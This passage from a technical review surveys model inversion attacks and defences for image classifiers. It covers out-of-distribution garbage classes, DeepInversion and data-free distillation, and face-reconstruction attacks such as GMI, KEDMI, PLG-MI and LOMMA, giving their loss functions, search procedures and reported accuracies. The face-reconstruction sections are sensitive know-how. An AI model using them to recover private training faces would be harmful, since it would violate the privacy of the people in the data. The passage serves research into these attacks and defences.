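The fully connected network leaks most on every dataset. As in the 2015 face experiments, weights tied to individual pixels make reconstruction easier. On SVHN, the transformer leaks slightly less than the convolutional network, contrary to the paper's conclusion that convolutional networks leak least on all four datasets.

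Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether 0.83 indicates memorisation. Handwritten digits resemble each other, and the comparison picks the best match from the whole training set. A new digit written by someone whose handwriting is not in MNIST might also score highly against its nearest match. The paper doesn't report a score for such digits or for inversions made without the extra terms.

### The garbage class and TIE

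Suhail and his co-authors also used their generator to train a classifier with an extra "garbage" class, a remedy that had failed on MNIST in 2014. At first, this class contains only random noise. After each epoch (a pass through the training data), the method inverts the current classifier and adds the generated images to the garbage class. The classifier is therefore trained on new fabricated images throughout, whereas Nguyen and colleagues collected theirs only after training had finished.

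In *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025) trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on images from three others. It put between 76.6% and 90.2% of each dataset's images into the garbage class.

Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, then made the selection stricter. TIE stands for training, inversion and exclusion, the three steps of each epoch. After inversion, the method computes an uncertainty for every image. Their formula simplifies to

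U = (1 − Σ p_i²) / (1 − 1/K)

where p_i are the classifier's output probabilities and K is the number of classes, including garbage. U is 0 when all the confidence is on one class and 1 when it is spread evenly. An inverted image enters the garbage class only if its uncertainty exceeds the average for the training images by more than half a standard deviation. (The paper prints the cosine term of the generator's loss with the opposite sign, which would reward similar images. Since the text describes it as a reward for diversity, this is presumably a slip.)

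The next table shows the average share of images from the other three datasets that ended up in the garbage class, calculated from the figures in both papers. In the baseline, the garbage class stays the same throughout training.

| Trained on | Fixed garbage class | All inversions added | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30.4% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 37.6% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| SVHN | 34.0% | 83.7% | 92.0% |
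| CIFAR-10 | 36.3% | 82.3% | 93.9% |

TIE did not reduce accuracy on the classifier's own task. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 84.7% for the baseline. Suhail and colleagues also included two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Across all thirty dataset pairings, TIE assigned between 80.1% and 99.4% of the unfamiliar images to the garbage class, a large and consistent gain over the baseline.

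TIE applies a second check, based on a threshold, to images that the garbage class misses. The two earlier papers on the garbage class report that every familiar image scored higher in confidence than every unfamiliar image the garbage class missed, so a threshold could separate them perfectly. In TIE's own results, the separation is much weaker. With a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images, the uncertainty score of the classifier trained on CIFAR-10 let through 61% to 82% of the missed images, depending on the dataset. Against CIFAR-100, the best of four scores let through 66%. Since the garbage class had missed 16.4% of CIFAR-100 images, about 11% of the dataset would pass both checks.

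Checking with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, worked much better for the classifier trained on MNIST. Fewer than 1% of the missed images passed this check.

These figures are consistent with the 2014 failure because the tests differ. Nguyen and colleagues ran a new search for fooling images against each retrained network, whereas the TIE experiments use ordinary images from other datasets, which nobody had optimised to fool the classifier. The fourteenth retrained MNIST network rejected nearly all the old fooling images, so it too would have looked safe without a new search.

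TIE's exclusion step gives a specific reason to doubt that it would withstand such a search, because it adds only uncertain inversions to the garbage class. A fabrication with a confidence near 1 has an uncertainty near 0, so it is left out, and the classifier is never trained to reject the fabrications it accepts with the most confidence. Leaving out confident inversions makes sense if those produced late in training are good likenesses of their class, as the published pictures suggest, because adding them to the garbage class would harm normal classification. But the rule can't distinguish a good likeness from a confident fabrication.

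The threshold check may also fail against a new search. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) drastically changed correctly classified images while preserving the classifier's confidence in the original class. On CIFAR-10 the classifier remained about 100% confident, while a second network, standing in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. Detectors based on confidence caught none of them. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance caught all of them until Borji included it in the search. The resulting images evaded that detector and still kept their labels.

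## Recognisable class images made from a classifier's own weights

Classifiers assigned near-certain confidence to the fooling images and counterfeits, which didn't look like anything. Other searches against fixed classifiers produce recognisable dogs, balloons and volcanoes, some without a generator trained on photographs. The difference can come from how the classifier was trained, from statistics of the training images that many networks store alongside their weights, or from an image prior that the researcher supplies. Only the first two are part of the model, so a leaked model could expose them but not the researcher's prior.

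### Classifiers trained to ignore invisible patterns

An ordinary classifier relies partly on non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but are invisible to people and easily destroyed by small changes. A gradient search can raise the confidence by adding such patterns and nothing else. Adversarial training discourages the classifier from using them. Instead of the average loss L(x, y) over images x with labels y, it minimises the average of the worst loss nearby:

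max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

At each step, the procedure searches for the small change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. A pattern that a change of size ε can erase or fake becomes much less useful, so the classifier has to rely on features that only larger changes can alter.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet with ε = 3. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, that is less than 0.01 per number on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used the finished classifier to make images of a chosen class by projected gradient ascent on the class score:

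1. Draw a starting image, the seed, from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real images of the class.
2. Change the pixels by a step of size 1 in the direction that lowers the loss for that class.
3. If the image is now more than 40 away from the seed, move it back to that distance (the projection).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 60 steps.

The search uses no smoothness penalty or generator. It may change the image by up to about 13 times as much as the changes used in training, so robust training evidently affects the gradient well beyond the range it covered.

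The seed, however, comes from real images of the class rather than from the classifier, because the Gaussian is fitted to those images. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 photographs per class, and Santurkar and colleagues shrank each one to 56 by 56 pixels, or 9,408 colour values, before fitting. With fewer photographs than colour values, every seed is the class average plus a random mixture of the photographs' deviations from it. Someone attacking a face classifier would not have photographs of the class and would need another starting point.

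Santurkar and colleagues measured image quality with the Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier is confident about each image and its predictions cover many classes. BigGAN and WGAN-GP are GANs trained on the real images.

| Source of images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

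The robust classifier's Inception Score on ImageNet overstates how realistic its images are. On the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, it scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, inputs optimised to sway a classifier. Such inputs often sway other classifiers too, which raises the Inception Score. Still, the randomly selected samples in the paper are recognisable even though the classifier is only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so producing recognisable images evidently doesn't require an accurate classifier.

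### Why the gradients look meaningful

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) had already reported that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow visible features such as edges. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over noisy copies of the input. The effect therefore doesn't depend on adversarial training. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, showed that the reverse also holds: rewarding such gradients directly during training produced more robust classifiers.

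A first-order approximation shows where the effect could come from. For small ε, the worst loss near an image is about

L(x, y) + ε‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Adversarial training therefore penalises the length of the gradient. Ordinary training depends only on the outputs at the training images and leaves the slope around them largely free. The robust classifier can't shrink its gradient to zero, since it still has to tell the classes apart. It can, however, give up sensitivity in directions that don't help with that.

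Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make this precise. They assume that real images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. At any image on it, the gradient of a class output splits into a part along the surface and a part g_off that points away from it. Weak random noise with variance σ² per pixel changes the output by a mean square of σ²‖g‖², of which σ²‖g_off‖² comes from the part of the noise that leaves the surface. The ratio

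‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

is therefore both the share of the classifier's noise sensitivity that comes from unnatural changes and the share of its gradient that points towards them. A classifier that hardly responds to unnatural changes must have a gradient that points along the surface, towards other natural-looking images.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie only in the parts of an image that carry information about the label, such as the animal and not the scenery. They hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie only in these parts, and support this hypothesis with correlations across robust models.

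Scenery can also carry information about the label, so a recognisable class image can show things that aren't part of the object. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to separate horses from zebras. It seems to have associated horses with blue sky, and it failed to turn zebras into plausible horses.

Robustness alone often isn't enough to produce a recognisable image. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, starting from uniform noise instead of a class seed and stopping as soon as the classifier's confidence passed 90%. The results still looked like noise for an ordinary network and for one that classified 43% of test images correctly under attack. For networks that classified 60% and 71% correctly under attack, only a few classes, such as dog and horse, gave recognisable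 animals.

Salvatore and colleagues also estimated how many directions the accepted images vary in, using the participation ratio:

d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

The λ_j are the variances along the principal directions of the sample. For real images of one class, d is about 10. For the ordinary network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and for the most robust networks it was about 250. Uniform noise varies in all 3,072 directions, so the ordinary network's d is high mostly because the search has to change noise very little before the network accepts it. The recognisable animal images came from the classes with the lowest d.

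The contrast with the ImageNet pictures suggests that the class seed and the longer search did part of the work there, although the datasets and the kind of robustness differed as well. Nor do robust classifiers judge images quite as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 top-ranked robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,008 synthesised images. They agreed with people's judgements 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, against an estimated ceiling of 86% to 88% from people's agreement with each other. (Whether robust training makes a face classifier leak more about private faces is a matter for the section on defences that limit what the classifier learns.)

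### Statistics that the network stores

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, each of these layers rescales every channel (the responses of one filter) using the channel's mean and variance over the current batch of images. It also keeps running averages of both numbers to use when the network later classifies images one at a time. The finished model therefore includes a summary of how its training images activated each of these layers.

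Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used this summary as an image prior. Their method, DeepInversion, starts a batch of images x from noise and minimises

L(x, y) + a·TV(x) + b·‖x‖ + f·R(x)

R(x) = Σ_l ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖

L is the cross-entropy for the chosen classes, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and a, b and f set how much each term counts. For each layer l, μ_l and σ²_l are the channel means and variances that the synthetic batch produces, and m_l and v_l are the stored ones.

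R compares the batch with the whole training set, regardless of class. It pulls the images towards the training data in general, while the classification loss determines what each image shows. In a face classifier, the stored numbers would describe the training set as a whole rather than any individual person.

The purpose was knowledge distillation without data. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, usually on real images. Yin and colleagues replaced those with synthetic images and then tested the student on real ones. For CIFAR-10 they added one term of the loss at a time, which separates the sources of information:

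| What guides the synthetic images | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.61% |
| + smoothness and pixel-size penalties | 29.98% |
| + stored means and variances | 91.43% |
| + disagreement between teacher and student | 93.26% |

The teacher's accuracy was 95.42%, and guessing would give 10%. The student learned almost nothing with the classification loss alone, and the hand-written penalties added little. Most of the gain came from the stored statistics. The last row adds a reward for images on which teacher and student disagree, so that new batches cover what the student has not yet learned.

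On ImageNet, DeepInversion produced detailed images of 224 by 224 pixels, with an Inception Score of 60.6, compared with 6.2 without the stored statistics. ResNet-18 assigned 94.4% of the images made from a ResNet-50 to the intended class, and VGG-11, which has a quite different architecture, assigned 80.1%. Without the stored statistics, these figures were 28.0% and 6.7%. The backgrounds were simplified, with plain green for grass and blue for ocean.

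A student trained from scratch on 140,000 of these images, for 250 epochs and with extra data augmentation, reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 77.26%. In a shorter run of 90 epochs, the synthetic images gave 68.0%, 127,000 photographs from the unrelated MS COCO collection gave 72.3%, and 215,000 real ImageNet images gave 76.1%. So when any real photographs are available, they may be better training data for the student than the inverted images.

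### A generator trained against a frozen teacher

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, used neither photographs nor stored statistics as a target. Their method, DAFL, trains a generator against the frozen teacher, as Suhail and Sethi later did, but gives the generator only random numbers and no class label. Its loss is

L = L_onehot + α·L_act + β·L_balance

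- L_onehot is the average of −log(q), where q is the teacher's confidence in whichever class it ranks first. It rewards confident predictions of any class.
- L_act is minus the average of ‖f‖₁, the summed size of the features that feed the teacher's last layer. Real images tend to activate these features more strongly than noise does.
- L_balance = (1/k) Σ p_j log p_j, where k is the number of classes and p_j is the average confidence in class j over the batch. It is lowest when all classes appear equally often.

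Chen and colleagues describe the teacher as a fixed discriminator. But the teacher was trained only to tell classes apart, so no term in the loss directly measures how realistic the images are.

The balance term turned out to be essential. On MNIST, a student trained with all three terms reached 98.20%, but only 42.07% without the balance term, because the generator can satisfy the other two with a few classes. MNIST is also an easy test, since images from an untrained generator already gave 88.01%. The results on small photographs are more telling:

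| Images used to train the student | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 14.89% | 1.44% |
| DAFL | 92.22% | 74.47% |
| Real training images | 94.34% | 76.87% |

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on CelebA, where it scored 80.03% against the teacher's 81.59%. The teacher predicted a single yes-or-no attribute, so this result doesn't show whether the method can recover identities.

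DAFL's images don't look like photographs. For MNIST, Chen and colleagues show the average of the generated images in each class. These averages resemble digits, but averaging can bring out a common shape that no single image shows clearly. Yin and colleagues call DAFL's CIFAR-10 images "unrecognizable" and compare them to fooling images. A student network can evidently learn to classify real photographs with 92% accuracy from images that people can't recognise, so high student accuracy is no evidence that the synthetic images visibly resemble the private data.

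*Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020) combined a generator with the stored statistics. Matching the statistics alone gave a CIFAR-10 student 94.61% accuracy, and adding a class reward raised this to 95.02%. As with DeepInversion, most of the useful information came from the stored statistics.

### Networks without batch normalisation

Vision transformers have no batch normalisation, so DeepInversion cannot use its most useful term on them. These networks cut an image into patches and use attention scores to weight each patch's contribution to the result. *Sparse Model Inversion* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) inverted them with only the classification loss and a smoothness penalty. Recognisable objects appeared, but usually in a small part of the image with noise around them, because the background barely affects the loss. Optimising the background patches lowered the loss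 from 10.78 to 10.69, while optimising the foreground patches lowered it to 0.12.

Hu and colleagues therefore drop the patches with the lowest attention during the search, which made it up to 3.79 times faster. Dropping them also removes some scenery the classifier associated with the object, such as mountains and lakes behind a bird.

Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, found that the discarded patches were still useful. When they kept only the top part of an image or a random selection of patches, a bee still emerged after more steps. Their method sets the most important patches aside as one finished image and continues the search on the rest. Each run yields several partial images, up to ten times faster than inverting whole images. They used these images to compress a transformer to 4-bit weights, and its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 81.7% to about 80%. But a compressed network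 starts from the original's weights, so this is a weaker test of the images than training a student from scratch.

CLIP, the image-and-text model, has no fixed list of classes, so a search maximises the similarity between the embeddings of an image and a text. Starting from noise, Salvatore and colleagues raised the similarity to 0.6, about twice the typical value for a real photograph and a simple description. The images still looked like noise, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

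*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes a more successful search, which scores 32 altered copies of the image at each of 1,000 steps. The alterations are random colour changes, shifts and blanked-out patches. The search produced interpretable images even with ordinary CLIP, and clearer images with less fine-grained noise with adversarially trained CLIP. The alterations presumably destroy patterns that work only at exact pixel positions, and so act as a hand-written prior that robust training supplements.

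### Rebuilding an image from logits with a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from noise and gradually removing it. It learns to do this from real images, so it supplies a strong prior from outside the classifier. A classifier can steer the model if each step also follows the classifier's gradient. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) tested this on ImageNet in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, using a diffusion model that already received the class label. The FID was 5.91 without a classifier, 2.97 with an ordinary one and 2.85 with a robust one. People preferred the images made with the robust classifier, but its FID was only slightly better than the ordinary one's. Because the diffusion model keeps the images realistic, robustness matters less than it does when searching over pixels directly.

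Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, rebuild an image from all the logits that a classifier computed for it. Their classifier has a special design that makes it easy to run backwards. Each block splits its input into two parts, x₀ and x₁, and computes

y = x₀ · s(x₁) + t(x₁)

where s and t are small networks and s is always positive. The block passes on y and discards x₁. To go back, a third network r guesses the discarded part from y, and the other part follows:

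x₁ = r(y), x₀ = (y − t(x₁)) / s(x₁)

With these values, the first formula gives exactly y, whatever r outputs. Finding an input with the right logits is therefore trivial, but that input need not look like a photograph.

The diffusion model supplies the realism. At each step it estimates the clean image, and the method shifts that estimate so that its logits become

(1 − λ) · current logits + λ · target logits

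with λ between 0 and 1, while changing the discarded information as little as possible. It then adds noise back and continues. Ehrlich and colleagues also tried replacing r with a constant. The blocks could still be inverted exactly, but the pictures drifted into strange colours, turned black or filled with noise.

For faces, the target was a vector of 40 logits for attributes such as glasses or high cheekbones. On 100 test images, the reconstructions agreed with the originals on an average of 92.3% of the attributes. Agreement was above 97% for hats, neckties and glasses, but few people in the dataset wear them, so a reconstruction without them would usually agree anyway. In a comparison with 6,000 images, agreement was 92.5% when measured with the classifier that had guided the search and 87.9% with an independent one.

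Ehrlich and colleagues compared this with diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which follows the gradient of an ordinary classifier. At its largest step size, DPS scored 92.2% with the classifier it optimised against but 73.0% with the independent one, so much of its apparent success was specific to the first classifier. On ImageNet, with 1,000 class logits as the target, DPS did better on the independent classifier, with up to 71.6% agreement on the top five classes against 49% for the other method. But DPS had a worse FID (50.4 against 30.7 at the same setting), and some of its images scored as the target class without depicting it.

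The classifier contributes only 40 numbers to each reconstructed face. The diffusion model fills in everything else, including most of what would make the face identifiable, so the result may not show the original person. The method also doesn't directly invert an existing ordinary classifier. One would first have to train a pseudo-invertible network to imitate it, and the exact match of logits would hold only for the imitation.

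## Face reconstruction with generators trained for the attack

A classifier with one class per person gives an attacker more useful information than one with 40 attribute logits, because it was trained to tell individuals apart. The GMI, KEDMI, PLG-MI and LOMMA attacks combine such a classifier with a face generator that the attacker trains on public photographs. They differ in how much the target classifier guides the generator's training and in how the search runs afterwards.

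The main experiments all use CelebA for both the private photographs of 1,000 people and the 30,000 public photographs of others. Researchers crop all images to the face and shrink them to 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels, or 12,288 numbers. The usual targets are VGG16, IR152 (a residual network with 152 layers, also called ResNet-152) and FaceNet64, which the early papers call face.evoLVe. All the attacks assume white-box access.

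The evaluation classifier is also a face.evoLVe network, trained first on a large collection of celebrity photographs and then on the private images. It is 96% accurate on the 1,000 people. But its design comes from the same published network as the third target, so it may be less able to detect reconstructions that exploit that target's quirks.

### GMI: searching among faces

GMI (generative model inversion) is the latent-code search that Zhang and colleagues introduced in *The Secret Revealer*. The attacker first trains a generator G and a discriminator D against each other on the public photographs:

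min over G, max over D: average of D(x) − average of D(G(z))

Here x is a public photograph and z is a random latent code. D returns a score instead of a probability, and the score is high for photographs. The photographs don't need names or labels.

GMI also rewards the generator for

average of ‖F(G(z₁)) − F(G(z₂))‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

where F stands for the features that the target classifier computes from an image. If all codes led to nearly the same features, the classifier would give every generated face nearly the same confidence, and the search would have nothing to follow.

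The attacker then freezes the generator and searches for the code that minimises

−D(G(z)) − 100 · log T_c(G(z))

where T_c is the target classifier's confidence in person c. The first term is the prior loss and the second is the identity loss. The search takes 1,500 steps from each of five random codes and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

These two terms have the same roles as the two factors in the warfarin attack, which weighted each gene variant by how common it was and how well it fitted the patient's dose. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a face x given the label c is proportional to p(c|x) · p(x). The classifier supplies the first factor, and the generator and discriminator stand in for the second. Zhang and colleagues use this to link accuracy to leakage. They prove that the more a classifier's confidence in the right label depends on the private part of an image,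 the better an ideal attacker can estimate that part. The proof assumes that the attacker knows p(x) exactly and recovers a whole distribution, whereas GMI has an approximate prior and returns one image.

GMI's attack accuracy was 28% on VGG16, 44% on IR152 and 46% on FaceNet64. The 2015 pixel search scored 0% on all three. A control that used the generator without the target classifier also scored 0% on all three, so realistic faces alone did not produce GMI's matches.

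### KEDMI: soft labels and a cloud of codes

GMI's reward for variety uses the target classifier's features but not its class outputs, so the generator learns nothing about which faces resemble which private person. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, changed this. In their method, KEDMI, the discriminator has 1,001 outputs, one for each private person and one for generated images. For every public photograph, it learns to reproduce the target classifier's full list of confidences, called a soft label, by minimising

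−Σ_k T_k(x) · log D_k(x)

where D_k is the discriminator's own confidence in person k. It also learns to recognise generated images, as usual.

The generator learns to match the average features that the discriminator computes from public photographs. Those features now include whatever helps to tell the private people apart, even though none of those people appear in the photographs. A small extra term in the training objective encourages images for which the target classifier concentrates its confidence on a few people, as it would for its training data.

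KEDMI also changes the search. It looks for a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single code, and draws codes as

z = μ + σε

where ε is fresh random noise. The search minimises the average loss over these draws. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a distribution of the private data for one person, and the published samples do vary in pose, expression and hair. But no term in the loss rewards variety. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so the loss is lowest when σ is zero and μ is the single best code. The remaining spread therefore depends on when the search stops, and is no measure of how much the private photographs vary.

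The cloud of codes still helped a great deal. On VGG16, Chen and colleagues measured 21% for GMI, 35% after adding soft labels, 43% after also adding the confidence term, and 47% for GMI with only the cloud of codes added. All the changes together gave 72%. The cloud adds no information about the private people, so its benefit must come from the search. One likely reason is that a code now scores well only if its neighbours do too, which rules out narrow peaks where the classifier is confident for no visible reason.

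An experiment with handwritten digits shows why the soft labels matter. The target classifier had classes only for the digits 0 to 4, and the public data contained only 5 to 9. When GMI attacked the class "0", it tended to produce a 6. The target classifier labelled this a 0 with high confidence because it had no class for 6, but an evaluation classifier with classes for all ten digits did not. GMI's attack accuracy was 8%, while KEDMI, with the same public data, produced recognisable zeros and reached 68%.

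On faces, KEDMI reached 72% accuracy against VGG16 and 81% against each of the other two target classifiers. Chen and colleagues measured only 21% to 32% for GMI, less than its inventors had reported. Part of the difference is probably because Chen and colleagues averaged accuracy over five reconstructions per person instead of keeping the one with the lowest identity loss.

### PLG-MI: strangers as stand-ins

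KEDMI's generator still receives only random numbers, so a search for one person has to cover inputs that produce faces of every kind. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (PLG-MI), also give the generator a class label. Training such a generator requires labelled images, but the attacker has no photographs of the private people. PLG-MI therefore uses photographs of strangers whom the target classifier scores as similar to them.

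**Ranking the public photographs.** The attacker runs every public photograph through the target classifier. For each private person, the attacker then sorts the photographs by the confidence in that person and gives the top n that person's label, called a pseudo-label. Here is a small example with invented confidences for six public photographs, three private people and n = 2:

| Public photograph | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
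|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.70** | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | **0.55** | 0.05 | **0.40** |
| C | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.10 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.15 | **0.75** |
| E | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| F | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.35 |

Person 1 gets photographs A and B, person 2 gets C and F, and person 3 gets D and B. Photograph B appears under two labels, and E, which resembles nobody in particular, is left out. Ranking within each column gives every person the same number of photographs. If the attacker had instead labeled each photograph with the person who received its highest confidence, person 1 would have three photographs and person 3 only one. With 1,000 people, some might have none.

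Yuan and colleagues used n = 30 images per person, or 30,000 labelled images for 1,000 people, and found that the choice of n made little difference. The top-ranked strangers often shared the target's gender, hair colour and skin tone but were clearly different people. This ranking needs only the output scores, so an attacker could learn such traits without training a generator.

**Training the generator.** The discriminator now receives an image together with a label y and minimises

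average of max(0, 1 − D(x, y)) + average of max(0, 1 + D(G(z, y), y))

It has to score a pseudo-labelled photograph above 1 and a generated image below −1, and gains nothing from going further. The generator minimises

−D(G(z, y), y) + 0.2 · identity loss(T(A(G(z, y))), y)

where A is a random alteration, such as a crop, flip, rotation or change of colour. The first term rewards images that look like photographs of the strangers assigned to y. The second rewards images that the target classifier assigns to y itself, and so pulls the generator from the strangers towards the private person.

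The discriminator supplies what Suhail and Sethi's counterfeits lacked, a comparison with real images.

**Searching with a margin.** For a chosen person c, the attacker fixes the label and searches only over z. The identity loss is the max-margin loss

−l_c + max l_j, over all j other than c

where l_c is the logit for person c. It is lowest when the target's logit is far above that of the closest rival. For the logits (2, 1, 0) the loss is −1, and for (10, 5, 0) it is −5. The derivative with respect to the first logit is −1 at both points, whereas that of the cross-entropy almost vanishes at the second. The search therefore keeps moving after the classifier is almost certain.

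The loss has no lower limit, but the generator keeps the result looking like a face. The search sums the loss over two randomly altered copies of each image to discourage solutions that depend on exact pixel positions. Using more than two copies brought little further gain.

With CelebA as public data, PLG-MI reached attack accuracies of 97% on VGG16, 100% on IR152 and 99% on FaceNet64. In the same tests, KEDMI reached 63%, 74% and 74%. Yuan and colleagues considered this setup too easy for their method and focused on public data from other datasets.

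They also trained a generator with one classifier's guidance and used it to attack another, with FaceScrub as the public data. They present the results as evidence that the generator learns something general. The numbers suggest something more specific:

| Classifier that guided the generator | Attack on VGG16 | Attack on IR152 | Attack on FaceNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55% | 81% | 76% |
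| IR152 | 57% | 68% | 68% |
| FaceNet64 | 54% | 71% | 57% |

In five of the six mixed pairs, the attack did better than when the target itself had guided the generator. All three classifiers were trained on the same private photographs but presumably have different quirks, so an image that satisfies two of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

### LOMMA: overfitting to one classifier

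Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much reconstructions depend on the classifier under attack. They passed 1,500 images that KEDMI had reconstructed from IR152 through a VGG16 trained on the same private data. For 26.7% of the images, the identity loss was low on IR152 but high on VGG16, which means they had fitted IR152's particular weights without reproducing the person's features.

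If several classifiers trained on the private data are available, the attacker can search against all of them at once. Chen and colleagues had already raised KEDMI's accuracy to 95% by attacking VGG16, IR152 and FaceNet64 together. An attacker with only one classifier has to train the others. Nguyen and colleagues train three small auxiliary networks of a different design to reproduce the target classifier's outputs on public photographs. This is knowledge distillation, as in DeepInversion, but with real photographs of other people. The search then minimises the average identity loss over the target and the auxiliary networks. The auxiliary networks can't contain more information about the private people than the target does, but they are unlikely to share all its quirks.

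The other half of LOMMA, whose name stands for logit maximisation and model augmentation, is a new identity loss. Starting from the logits (2, 1, 0), a search that uses cross-entropy can raise the first by 2 or lower both others by 2, and either change raises the confidence from 0.67 to about 0.94. Nguyen and colleagues argue that only the first change brings the image closer to the private photographs, and so they reward the target's logit alone:

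−p · w_c + λ‖p − p_reg‖²

Here p is the feature vector that feeds the last layer, and w_c is that layer's weight vector for person c, so p · w_c is the logit (with any constant included). Without the second term, the search could raise the logit just by making the features larger. The second term keeps them close to p_reg, a typical feature vector estimated from 5,000 public photographs. In practice, the second term made little difference. On IR152, the logit loss raised KEDMI's accuracy from 80.5% to 90.3% without it and to 92.5% with it.

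PLG-MI's max-margin loss rewards lowering the highest logit among the non-target classes. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a distraction in their argument for LOMMA's logit loss. Neither study compared the two losses, so neither settles which is better. Both losses avoid the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy, which may explain much of their success.

The changes helped GMI even more than KEDMI. On IR152, GMI rose from 30.6% to 61.2% with the auxiliary models, to 78.5% with the logit loss and to 82.4% with both. With both, GMI outperformed ordinary KEDMI on all three targets, although its generator was trained without soft labels. A better search could therefore provide much of KEDMI's original advantage. The changes added little computing time. Reconstructing 300 people's faces with KEDMI took 0.60 hours on one graphics card instead of 0.35, excluding generator training.

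Higher attack accuracy did not always produce more natural images. On IR152, adding LOMMA to KEDMI increased the share of reconstructions that the evaluation classifier assigned to the target identity, but worsened FID from 28.1 to 36.8.

These are the attack accuracies that the inventors first reported, with CelebA as the public data:

| Attack | VGG16 | IR152 | FaceNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI (2019) | 28% | 44% | 46% |
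| KEDMI (2020) | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| PLG-MI (2023) | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| KEDMI with LOMMA (2023) | 90% | 93% | 93% |

The table gives the rates at which an evaluation classifier accepted the reconstructed images. Ho and colleagues later had a different kind of model judge such images and found much lower rates of real likeness.

### Public data from another source

Public and private photographs from CelebA show different people, but they share a source, a style and a way of framing the face. A real attacker would seldom have such a close match. Yuan and colleagues repeated the attacks with other public collections:

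| Target | Attack | CelebA | FFHQ | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | GMI | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| VGG16 | KEDMI | 63% | 34% | 5% |
| VGG16 | PLG-MI | 97% | 89% | 55% |
| FaceNet64 | GMI | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| FaceNet64 | KEDMI | 74% | 47% | 9% |
| FaceNet64 | PLG-MI | 99% | 95% | 57% |

(The table leaves out IR152 because its published FFHQ results for KEDMI and PLG-MI repeat the CelebA results digit for digit, apparently by mistake.)

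GMI and KEDMI almost stopped working when their generators were trained on FaceScrub. Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop and suggest that FaceScrub is a poor source because of its low resolution, poor lighting and partly visible faces. PLG-MI's performance fell much less. Its ranking step probably helps, since it selects the photographs from each collection that the target classifier scores as closest to the private people. The max-margin loss also improved results more with FaceScrub than with FFHQ.

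Part of the loss in accuracy comes from how the faces are framed. When Zhang and colleagues trained GMI's generator on PubFig83, a collection of photographs of 83 public figures, attack accuracy on VGG16 fell from 78% to 48%. It recovered to 67% after they rotated the faces to level the eyes and cropped out the background. These accuracies are far above the 28% GMI reached in the main experiment. They nearly match the results of a separate test in which the attacker already had the person's photograph with the middle of the face masked, so they presumably come from that easier task.

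Attack accuracy also depends on the amount of public data, though not in proportion. KEDMI's accuracy on FaceNet64 was 81.4% with the usual number of photographs, 79.1% with half as many, and 58.3% with a tenth (about 3,000). LOMMA raised the last figure to 74.4%, mostly through the logit loss, since auxiliary models learn less from fewer photographs.

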